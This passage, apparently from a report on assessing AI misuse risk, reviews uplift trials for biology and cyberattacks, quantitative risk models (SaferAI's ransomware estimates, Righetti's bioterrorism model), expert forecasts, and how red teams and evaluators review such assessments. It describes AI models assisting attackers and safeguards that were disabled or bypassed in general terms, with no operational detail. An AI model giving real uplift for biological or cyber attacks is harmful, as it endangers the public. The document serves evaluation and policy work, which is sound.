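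AI helped novices most with the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because beginners seem to have gained basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Such help could weaken the motivational barriers that NIST describes, even if few beginners finish an attack. This trial, unlike the laboratory one, left the models' safeguards in place, so its results describe the products as sold. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, so the results probably understate what the models could contribute without them.

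The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are much weaker than current ones. A novice's lack of skill matters much less when a model can carry out an entire attack from a single goal, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardened network. The risk then depends more on whether the novice can get access to the model and whether its safeguards hold.

### What a non-significant result shows

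A difference is statistically significant if it would rarely arise by chance when the AI makes no difference. The main result of the laboratory trial was far from significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the result does not show that the models had no effect.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The work turned out to be much harder, and only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

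The confidence interval is more informative than the label "not significant". For the core tasks, the AI group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times that of the internet group. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing success by three quarters or more than doubling it, but are hard to reconcile with a fivefold or greater increase. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into capable virologists within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users' skill with them keep improving.

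Significant results in the same trial should also be interpreted carefully. The advantage in growing cells narrowly missed significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 who attended regularly. Excluding people who drop out can distort a comparison, though here the two groups lost almost equal numbers. With several tasks and several ways of counting, one favorable result is not very surprising. The consistent advantage across almost all the intermediate steps is more persuasive, though it came from an exploratory analysis.

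### Why written and laboratory results differ

Part of the gap between the written and laboratory results comes from how the studies express them. In growing cells, the success rate rose from 55.3 to 68.8 percent, which is a 1.25-fold increase in the rate but a 1.8-fold increase in the odds. An odds ratio of 4.16 therefore can't be compared directly with a success ratio of 1.42. Converting them to the same scale narrows the gap but leaves a large one. Better models don't explain the gap, because Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used models of much the same generation.

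A model can often supply the complete answer to a written test, but in the laboratory someone still has to carry out the procedure by hand, notice when something looks wrong and fix it. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and have trouble putting into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

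Novices are also poor judges of what a model tells them. Experts write most benchmark questions in precise technical language, and an expert using a chatbot can spot a bad suggestion or ask a better question. In one laboratory task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

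Some participants made little use of the models. According to Hong and colleagues, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. More training could increase use, but heavier users did not succeed more often at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Time may also have helped the internet group, since people can learn from their failures over eight weeks with unlimited attempts, while a written question gives little feedback to someone who does not know the answer.

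A high score on a written trial is weak evidence that a novice could do the physical work. It is better evidence about misuse that happens entirely on a computer, and about people who have the practical skills and lack only the knowledge.

### Trials with experts

Developers have begun to test such people. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview included two uplift trials, one on virology laboratory protocols and the other on a biological catastrophe scenario.

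*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card, reports that participants in the first trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The wiki entry *Claude Mythos Preview* gives an average of 11.6 for people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and in the second trial no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The models clearly helped, but participants did better with the older Opus model than with the newer one, so small differences between models in such trials may be due to chance or to the choice of participants.

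*The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic gave six teams 16 hours for a task on defending crops against disease. Each team had a biologist and a specialist in language models, and only some of the biologists were experts in plant disease. All six teams used Claude Mythos 5. The exercise can help show whether specialist knowledge still matters when everyone has the model. Although it resembles an uplift trial, it cannot measure uplift because no team worked without the model.

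Anthropic's overall judgments draw on more than these trials. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged the model to be below its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but described this judgment as much less clear than for earlier models. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review, encouraged the company to expand its tests with human participants.

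### The dispute over the baseline

The measured uplift from Mythos Preview also depends on the baseline. Its users made about seven fewer critical errors than people with the internet alone, and about two fewer than people using Opus 4.6. Both figures are correct, so a developer could present the new model as a small step by choosing the second.

Most trials use the first kind of baseline. Hong and colleagues blocked language models for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. Zhang and colleagues also excluded such summaries. Their trials therefore measure uplift over an internet without AI, which few people still use. This comparison shows how much language models have changed what a novice can do, but not how much one more model would add.

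People who include rival models in the baseline argue that only the difference a release makes should count. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for models that only offer capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that surpass the best closed models.

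Measuring only marginal risk can hide a large total increase, because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose ten models come out one after another and each raises the risk by 5 percent over the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, yet the total risk has grown by 63 percent. The baseline can also rise quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models now trail closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a developer waits half a year, the ability it was worried about may already be part of the baseline.

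A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's example of the tools available in 2021, avoids this problem. But a developer cannot use it to determine whether withholding its own model would prevent any harm. It also becomes outdated as attackers gain access to newer tools.

Two models with equal abilities may also pose different risks, because a company can restrict or withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless warn against assuming that closed models are safer, because their safeguards can fail too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm may follow, since later training can weaken a model's protections. It proposes explicit triggers for repeating the comparison.

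The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer considering one release needs to know how much that release changes the risk. A government deciding how much to spend on screening, policing or public health needs to know how much the total risk has risen, whoever caused it. Assessors could report both figures by running a trial with three groups (internet only, an existing model and the new model). Such a trial would need more participants, because the difference between two good models is usually smaller than the difference between using a model and using none.

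### Do novices lack knowledge or practical skill?

Sceptics doubt that better answers from AI models lead to more attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It found uncertainty in both the theories of how AI might increase the risk and the tests of those theories. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that information may not be a major barrier and that later stages of an attack may offer better opportunities to stop it.

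The argument from tacit knowledge strengthens this case. If the hard part of making a biological weapon is practical skill, a chatbot that recites the literature perfectly does not remove the main obstacle. The laboratory trial is the best evidence for this view. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, eight weeks and models without their usual filters, yet only about one in twenty completed the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and obtain materials without attracting attention.

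The same trial also provides evidence against the argument. Researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because it depends on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a chatbot. Some tacit knowledge is apparently easier to acquire than the sceptics assume, perhaps because videos now show techniques that books could not. AI models are also getting better at helping people with such skills. AISI reports that in mid-2025, models outperformed experts for the first time at diagnosing laboratory problems from images.

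People who are more concerned also question the focus on novices. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a response to the laboratory trial, argues that experts will benefit from a model before novices do, so uplift among novices is a late warning sign. It points out that the members of Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax attacker were not novices. Someone with partial training may be held back by one or two specific gaps that a language model can fill. If so, a trial could find no effect on novices while the model was already helping the people most likely to succeed.

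Since 2024, it has become untenable to claim that language models give no advantage over the internet on written biology tasks. The claim that the need for practical skill still stops most beginners has held up better, at least for mid-2025 models. The concern about trained people is plausible and fits the historical cases, but it is difficult to test because experts differ so much in what they already know. Anthropic's virology trial scored written protocols, so it could not show how much the model would help a trained biologist in the lab.

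## Estimating likelihood and harm

Even an exact measurement of uplift leaves open how much harm will follow. If an AI system doubles a beginner's chance of completing an attack, the effect on the public depends on how many people try, how often they try and how much damage each success does. A risk model combines these quantities in one calculation. For misuse, the basic formula is

*R* = *N* × *a* × *p* × *h*

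An assessor can calculate the expected harm per year from a given kind of misuse as *R* = *N* × *a* × *p* × *h*, where *N* is the number of actors who attempt it, *a* is the average number of attempts each makes per year, *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success, in dollars or deaths. The harm that AI adds is *R* for attackers with AI minus *R* for attackers without it.

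AI can raise every factor. It may encourage more people to try, and automation may let each of them try more often. Because the factors multiply, if AI raised each one by 20 percent, the expected harm would roughly double.

The first three factors together give the expected number of successful attacks per year. For a common crime, that may be in the hundreds. For a rare catastrophe, it may be 0.001, effectively a one-in-a-thousand chance of one that year. Multiplying by *h* merges likelihood and severity, which Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep apart, so careful risk modelers also report the two separately.

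### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI published a procedure for filling in this formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The researchers object that developers' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, where a high test score triggers precautions but doesn't show how large the risk was or how much the precautions reduced it.

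The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined types of actor, target and attack into 560 possibilities, far too many to model. They kept nine, ranging from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that spies on foreign institutions. They favored common, realistic attacks and left out those where they expected AI to make little difference.

Next, they divide each scenario into the four factors and break down the probability of success by attack step. For the steps, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups attackers' methods under 14 goals, such as gaining access to a network. A step belongs in the risk model only if failing at it would defeat the attack. Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each estimate easier to give and shows where AI matters most. But experts who judge an attack as a whole may account for routes that a list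 of steps leaves out.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the value of each factor when attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers draw on police reports, surveys by security companies and past cases, and a specialist reviews the result. The data are poor because attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often keep quiet. To test the review process, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer questioned all three, but said two of them were only a little high. This is weak evidence that such reviews catch mistakes, because the test involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors.

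The fourth step uses test results as "key risk indicators", which are measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about a factor in the risk model. Uplift trials would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date, so Murray and colleagues use benchmarks. From two dozen cyber benchmarks they chose Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. They assigned one of the two to each factor, and some of the matches are poor. For example, their estimate of how often victims pay a ransom depends on Cybench, which does not test negotiation. They acknowledge this and hope to find better indicators.

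The fifth step is expert elicitation. For instance, the researchers ask experts to suppose that a criminal group has full access to an AI system, and that a certain benchmark task is the hardest the system can reliably solve. They then ask how likely the group would be to succeed at a step. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately revise their answers, but they do not have to agree. This procedure is a modified Delphi study, which collects estimates in rounds.

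SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, because each scenario required about 50 estimates per expert, with written reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, the researchers combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a range of possible values with their probabilities, and arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to the total harm. The researchers calculate that total with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for every factor, choosing likelier values more often, works out the annual harm, and repeats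 this many thousands of times. The results show how probable each level of harm is if the experts' beliefs are right. Each round uses values from a single expert, so the simulation preserves patterns such as one person being pessimistic about several factors at once.

### A worked example

Murray and colleagues work through one baseline in full. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

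| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | Given only for individual steps |
| Harm per success: recovery | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |
| Harm per success: ransom | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |

Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year, with a 6.4 percent success rate, would complete 128 attacks a year. At about $0.8 million per attack, the expected annual harm would be roughly $102 million. The harm per attack includes an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30 percent of victims each pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. Most of the harm is therefore the cost of repairs and lost business.

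Suppose a test led experts to believe that a new AI system would raise the success rate to 9.6 percent and change nothing else. The expected harm would rise by half, to about $154 million. If the system also led five more groups to take up this kind of crime, the expected harm would be about $230 million.

Such a calculation depends heavily on assumptions, as the estimate of the number of groups shows. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal groups, treat 200 as large enough, and then narrow these down by preferred victims and methods. To narrow them by method, they use the share of attacks that involve the method, as if each group always worked in one way. If groups alternated between methods, more groups would use a given method but each would make fewer attempts with it, so the number of groups and the number of attempts per group are less distinct than the table suggests.

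As a check, they calculate what the criminals would earn. The example implies about $21 million a year in ransoms for these ten groups, or about $600 million if everyone in the estimated pool of criminals earned the same. One estimate of actual ransom payments worldwide in 2024 is $813 million. It is reassuring that the two totals are of the same order of magnitude, but errors in the assumed number of groups and in their income could be cancelling each other out.

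### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. They estimated that the October 2025 AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and that the hypothetical system raised it further. The largest increase from the October 2025 AI was for amateurs using deceptive e-mails, for which AI can write personalized messages and collect information about the recipients.

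AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. No single factor explained most of the increase, and the number of attempts per actor was never the main one. The simulated experts thought more attempts would put criminals at greater risk of detection. The researchers found no clear sign that AI would let the same attackers take on larger victims with ransomware, and mixed results for attacks on infrastructure.

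The researchers had already excluded scenarios where they expected little uplift, so the increase in seven of nine scenarios does not show that AI makes most cybercrime worse. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated harm fell when attackers used AI, but these results are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, with less room for very high values, which lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed.

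Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario from the worked example. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were as much as 70 percent lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans estimated a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. A few very high estimates account for much of the human average. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low, but there is no record of actual harm to show which group is right.

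Neither group was fully consistent. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system. For one factor, a human expert gave the same estimate at every level of capability. In another case, an expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they present as a starting point for criticism. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defenses to prioritize. Even the comparisons require caution, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others. The results are also dated, and those for the hypothetical system may now be the better guide. The best systems of October 2025 solved about 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench, and models have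 since broken into a protected test network without human help.

### A risk model for bioterrorism

Righetti's study of lone-wolf epidemic terrorism uses a similar calculation for an event that has never happened. It has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police
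- the share who would attempt such an attack in a given year
- the probability that a release would start an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

The first three give the number of people able to carry out an attack, the first five give the annual probability of an epidemic, and all six give the expected deaths. Righetti estimates the first four separately for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else.

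The AI scenario depends on two hypothetical test results. In one, AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to complete a demanding virology task within three months. In the other, experts appointed by the US national security community judge AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. Righetti assumes that nobody introduces new safeguards in response. The brackets contain 90 percent intervals:

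| Output | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 [23,000 to 405,000] | 981,000 [206,000 to 4.87 million] |
| Annual probability of a lone-wolf epidemic | 0.15% [0.02% to 1.4%] | About 1.0% [0.15% to 13%] |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 [146 to 35,000] | 14,000 [1,200 to 305,000] |

Outside reviewers gave similar central estimates. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the probability only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack.

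Only part of the increase follows from the test results. Righetti also assumes that AI would double trained biologists' success in the laboratory, and that graduates and others would be twice as willing to try once they knew that AI could help. These assumptions are reasonable, but neither test would measure them. The planning test has no direct effect on the calculation. AI would make planning easier but also bring in less able people, and Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel. A developer whose model passed only the planning test therefore could not use these results to estimate the added risk.

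No one has shown that AI meets the laboratory condition. The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to the one Righetti describes, and it found no overall benefit to novices from using AI. But its uncertainty interval includes a success rate of about 17 percent with AI, compared with 6.6 percent without it, so the trial does not quite rule out an increase of 10 percentage points.

Willingness to attempt an attack is even harder to estimate. Righetti compares it with the frequency of other rare crimes, including plots against US presidents, and estimates 0.3 attempts per million trained biologists per year, with an interval from 0.03 to 3. Some surveyed experts gave much higher values, which Righetti considered unreasonable and treated as an upper limit. Testing an AI system cannot reduce this hundredfold uncertainty, although intelligence agencies may have better evidence.

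### Why multiplying the inputs gives a different answer

Multiplying Righetti's 0.15 percent chance of an epidemic by the average of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year. The reported figure is lower, at 2,000, because it is a median, the value that half of the simulated results exceed.

The average can be much larger than the median when a quantity has a small chance of being enormous. Righetti thinks an epidemic might cause between 100,000 and 10 million deaths. If the possibilities followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, the median would be 1 million and the average about 2.7 million, because the worst epidemics raise the average much more than the median. Multiplying the median by 0.15 percent gives 1,500 deaths, which is closer to the reported 2,000 than the roughly 4,000 given by the average.

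Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", but it is a median, and in statistics an expected value is an average. With the same kind of curve and the interval in the table, the average would be about 9,000 deaths a year. Someone who wants to compare the risk with the cost of preventing it should use the average, because the median is largely unaffected by the disasters that matter most.

Adding groups together causes another discrepancy. Suppose two groups of criminals will each make 1, 10 or 100 attacks next year, with equal probability. The median for each group is 10, and these add up to 20. But the median total is 101, because there is a five-in-nine chance that at least one group makes 100 attacks.

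Multiplying the endpoints of ranges can make the total look more uncertain than it is. In the ransomware example, multiplying the low values for groups and attempts gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high values gives 20,000. But if the two factors are independent, the chance that both fall below their 5th percentiles is only 0.25%. A simulation takes this into account.

The harm estimates in the same example can easily mislead because they were calculated differently. The baseline of about $102 million comes from multiplying single values. The most likely harm with the AI of October 2025 and simulated experts, about $103 million, is the peak of a simulated distribution that extends from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The small gap between the two figures is therefore not good evidence that AI made almost no difference. A fair comparison would use the same statistic from two simulations.

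### Asking experts for the probability directly

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability and let them decide how to reach it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate among the experts was 0.3 percent.

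That estimate rose to 1.5 percent when participants assumed that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot failed experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

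The risk may not now be 1.5 percent, because the experts may have imagined a world in which AI was also much more advanced in other ways. If the test was easier for AI than they expected, passing it is also weaker evidence of danger. In the laboratory trial, novices with models of o3's generation completed no more of the core tasks than novices without them. But experts who misjudged the pace of progress by five years or more may also have underestimated other dangers. They would need to answer the question again with this knowledge.

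Experts in the survey also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Experts therefore think these measures could prevent most of the added risk, at least if they work as described.

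These estimates look similar to Righetti's, but that is only weak confirmation. The survey covers epidemics caused by anyone, including states, and its death threshold is ten times as high. Righetti also used answers from this survey to help set several parameters.

### The dispute over numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make an assessment easier to criticize. Two experts can agree that AI "significantly" increases a risk when one means by 10 percent and the other means tenfold. If they estimate each factor, they can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage. A simulation can also show which factor contributes most to the uncertainty, and therefore where another study would be most valuable.

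Experts who write down their estimates can see where they disagree, but they may still disagree afterward, for example about how many people want to commit mass murder. Righetti notes that Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

Numerical estimates also allow comparisons with costs and legal limits. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths per year at about $100 billion, which a government could compare with the cost of safeguards. OpenAI's definition of severe harm concerns the damage if a disaster happens, so an epidemic that killed millions would count as severe however unlikely it was. Righetti mistakenly compares this definition with the $100 billion, which already takes into account that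 the disaster probably won't happen.

Critics reply that forecasts of rare events have no track record. Nobody can check whether the annual risk of a lone-wolf epidemic is 0.15 or 1 percent by waiting a few years, and forecasting elections well does not show that someone can judge such small probabilities. Defenders of numerical estimates can point out that some parts of the calculation are testable. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift trials and compare them with the results. For common crimes such as ransomware, estimates could be checked against annual statistics, although AI systems and defenses change so fast that it is hard to tell what caused a rise or fall.

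Attackers also adapt, unlike the parts of a nuclear reactor, and a widely reported attack may inspire imitators. One ransomware group in the cyber study became known for encrypting and stealing data, but now increasingly only steals it. The cyber risk models also leave out improvements in defense, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster. Regularly updating the estimates helps with gradual changes, but it helps less when attackers respond to the safeguard whose benefit the assessor wants to estimate, because the old success rates no longer apply.

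Another objection is that the factors are not independent. People are more likely to attempt an attack they expect to succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not model the link between the number of actors and the probability of success. Suppose there are either 5 or 15 groups, and their success rate is either 3 or 10 percent, with even odds in each case. If each group tries once, the expected number of successes is 0.65 when the two factors are independent. If the higher values always occur together, it is 0.825, or 27 percent more. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by having experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, but for computational reasons they do not link every quantity to every other.

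Critics also worry about false precision. A figure such as 0.15 percent looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without its interval, which in Righetti's case spans a factor of 70. The interval itself can also be too narrow. Murray and colleagues ask experts how uncertain they are about the average harm, but acknowledge that this probably underestimates rare, extreme losses, which they recommend modeling separately. Analysts could instead report estimates in broad bands that each cover a factor of ten, which loses some detail but makes the uncertainty harder to overlook.

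A comparison can still be useful when the intervals are wide. Righetti's intervals with and without AI overlap, but this is compatible with AI raising the risk, because much of their width comes from unknowns that are the same in both cases, such as how likely a released virus is to start an epidemic. If that probability is half as large as Righetti thinks, both estimates fall by half and the sevenfold increase remains. The increase is therefore more certain than either estimate, provided that AI has the assumed effect on people's ability and willingness to attack.

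## How misuse assessments are reviewed

A misuse assessment rests on many judgments, so readers need to know who has checked it. A reviewer can ask whether the assessors chose the right misuse cases, whether their tests would have revealed a dangerous capability, whether the results support the stated level of risk, and whether the developer's decision follows from that risk. An assessment can do well on three of these and fail on the fourth. For example, a company could carefully test whether its model helps novices but not whether it helps trained scientists, or it could estimate the risk correctly and then release the model without adequate safeguards.

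METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why separate verdicts are useful, although it concerns AI that speeds up AI research rather than misuse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A single verdict of "agree" or "disagree" would have hidden one of these findings.

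### Who does the reviewing

Internal review bodies are closest to the release decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has committed to recording its reasons for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Such a group can see unpublished tests and confidential plans, but its members work for a company that earns money from releasing models.

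Developers also hire outside specialists for specific tasks. Anthropic, for instance, had graders from Deloitte score the attack plans in its uplift trial. These specialists can judge the work they receive, but their contracts may not include checking whether the developer chose the right cases.

Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, publish findings under their own names. Some now work as "embedded" evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. METR began to receive this access at Anthropic in October 2026, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Such access matters because some failures occur outside the model. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), and nobody could have discovered this by testing only the version that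 customers use.

Government institutes run their own tests and can draw on security services for expertise. The two most prominent are the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. They can test open-weight models without permission, but for closed models they depend largely on the developer's cooperation. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, a kind of access ordinary customers lack. The institutes also work on common methods. According to NIST, CAISI and its foreign counterparts discussed best practices for automated evaluations at a meeting in December 2025.

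Academic peer reviewers work from a manuscript. They can challenge the choice of cases and the reasoning, but they usually cannot rerun a test on an unreleased model. Peer review is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in 2026, when better models were available.

| Reviewer | Choice of cases | Tests | Inference to risk | Decision |
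|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal body | Can examine it | Can examine them | Can examine it | Advises on it |
| Contracted specialist | Only if the contract covers it | Runs or grades some | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Independent evaluator with brief access | Chooses its own cases | Runs its own | With limited evidence | Rarely |
| Embedded evaluator | Can examine it | Can examine them | Can examine it | Can see how the company made it |
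| Government institute | Chooses its own cases | Runs its own | Often leaves it to the developer | Only with legal powers |
| Academic peer reviewer | As the paper describes it | As the paper describes them | Can examine it | Rarely |

### Incentives in three kinds of red team

Goldstein and Sastry compare three ways to organize a red team. Sastry worked at OpenAI when they published the comparison.

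A company can use its own employees to review misuse assessments. They often know the best elicitation techniques, because many of these originate inside AI companies. But employees may share the same assumptions and have little time. If they believe the company wants to release a product, they also have a reason to play down a risk or avoid looking for new kinds of misuse. This bias is probably most harmful in the choice of use cases, because someone can question the result of a weak test, but a case that was left out has no result to question.

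A company can instead hire outside contractors. They bring a wider range of expertise, care less about company policy and can raise the alarm if a release seems premature. However, they still work for the company, which often requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Goldstein and Sastry worry that these contractors could become captured by the industry, or that companies might design the exercise mainly to reassure regulators. Among other things, they suggest rewarding contractors who find the most serious risks, as software companies do for security flaws. This would give contractors an incentive to find problems, although they might also exaggerate them.

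Under the last arrangement, a third party oversees the testing, either by agreement or because the law requires it. The third party could be a government institute or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. It could vet each tester once, whereas now three companies would each have to do so separately, and it could set rules for confidentiality agreements and information hazards. Goldstein and Sastry compare it to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars independently of their makers. They also suggest that a government could carry out a few mandatory tests and leave a larger number of lower-risk tests to companies.

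Third-party oversight does the most to reduce the developer's control over what the public learns. But a government overseer needs enough money and skilled staff, and an industry-led overseer would still answer to the companies whose models it oversees.

### The review of the GovAI bioterrorism study

The review of Righetti's risk model for lone-wolf epidemic terrorism is unusually well documented. It began with double-blind peer review, in which the author and reviewers do not know each other's identities. GovAI, Righetti's employer, does this for all its reports.

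Eleven other people then checked the risk model by making their own estimates. Six were specialists in fields such as biosecurity, unconventional weapons and biostatistics. Righetti recruited them through convenience sampling (choosing people who were easy to reach), but deliberately included some whose published views differed. The other five were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended them for the quality of their answers in its earlier survey on biological risk, and Righetti did not know their views beforehand.

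The exercise took place in March and April 2025. Righetti paid each specialist $1,000 and each superforecaster $400, and advised them to spend about five hours on it. They received a draft of Righetti's reasoning and an interactive version of the risk model. For each type of attacker, they entered a low and a high value for every parameter, such as the share of people able to make a virus in a laboratory. The model showed the estimate that followed from their values, and they could give a different final estimate if they distrusted the calculation. Afterward, Righetti circulated a summary of the answers and reasons, pointed out clear mistakes, and let everyone revise their answers.

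| Median estimate | Righetti | All reviewers | Specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, without the AI help | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with it | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, without the AI help | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year, with it | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti concludes that the reviewers' estimates mostly matched the original ones, though they were somewhat lower for some results. That conclusion is fair given how uncertain the reviewers were. Their typical range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for the number of deaths.

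The estimates of what AI adds differ more than the totals do. Righetti's figures imply 12,000 additional deaths a year, all reviewers' figures imply 6,000, and the specialists' figures imply 2,000. These differences are rough because each median may come from a different person. But the specialists also expected AI to help fewer people. With AI, their median estimate of how many people could make a known virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's rose from 89,000 to 981,000. The added risk matters more than the total for a developer deciding on safeguards, so the similar totals make the review look more supportive than it was.

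The medians also hide disagreement among individuals. On some parameters, two reviewers gave 90 percent ranges that did not overlap at all.

### What agreement is worth without an outcome

No outcome can settle how likely a lone attacker is to cause an epidemic, so reviews have to rely on agreement between reviewers instead. That agreement is stronger evidence the more independently the reviewers reached their estimates.

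Suppose 11 reviewers each give an estimate that is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, the average (on a logarithmic scale) will typically be wrong by only a factor of two. If half of the variance comes from errors that all the reviewers share, the average will typically be wrong by a factor of about five and a half. Adding reviewers would hardly help, because the shared error alone amounts to a factor of about five.

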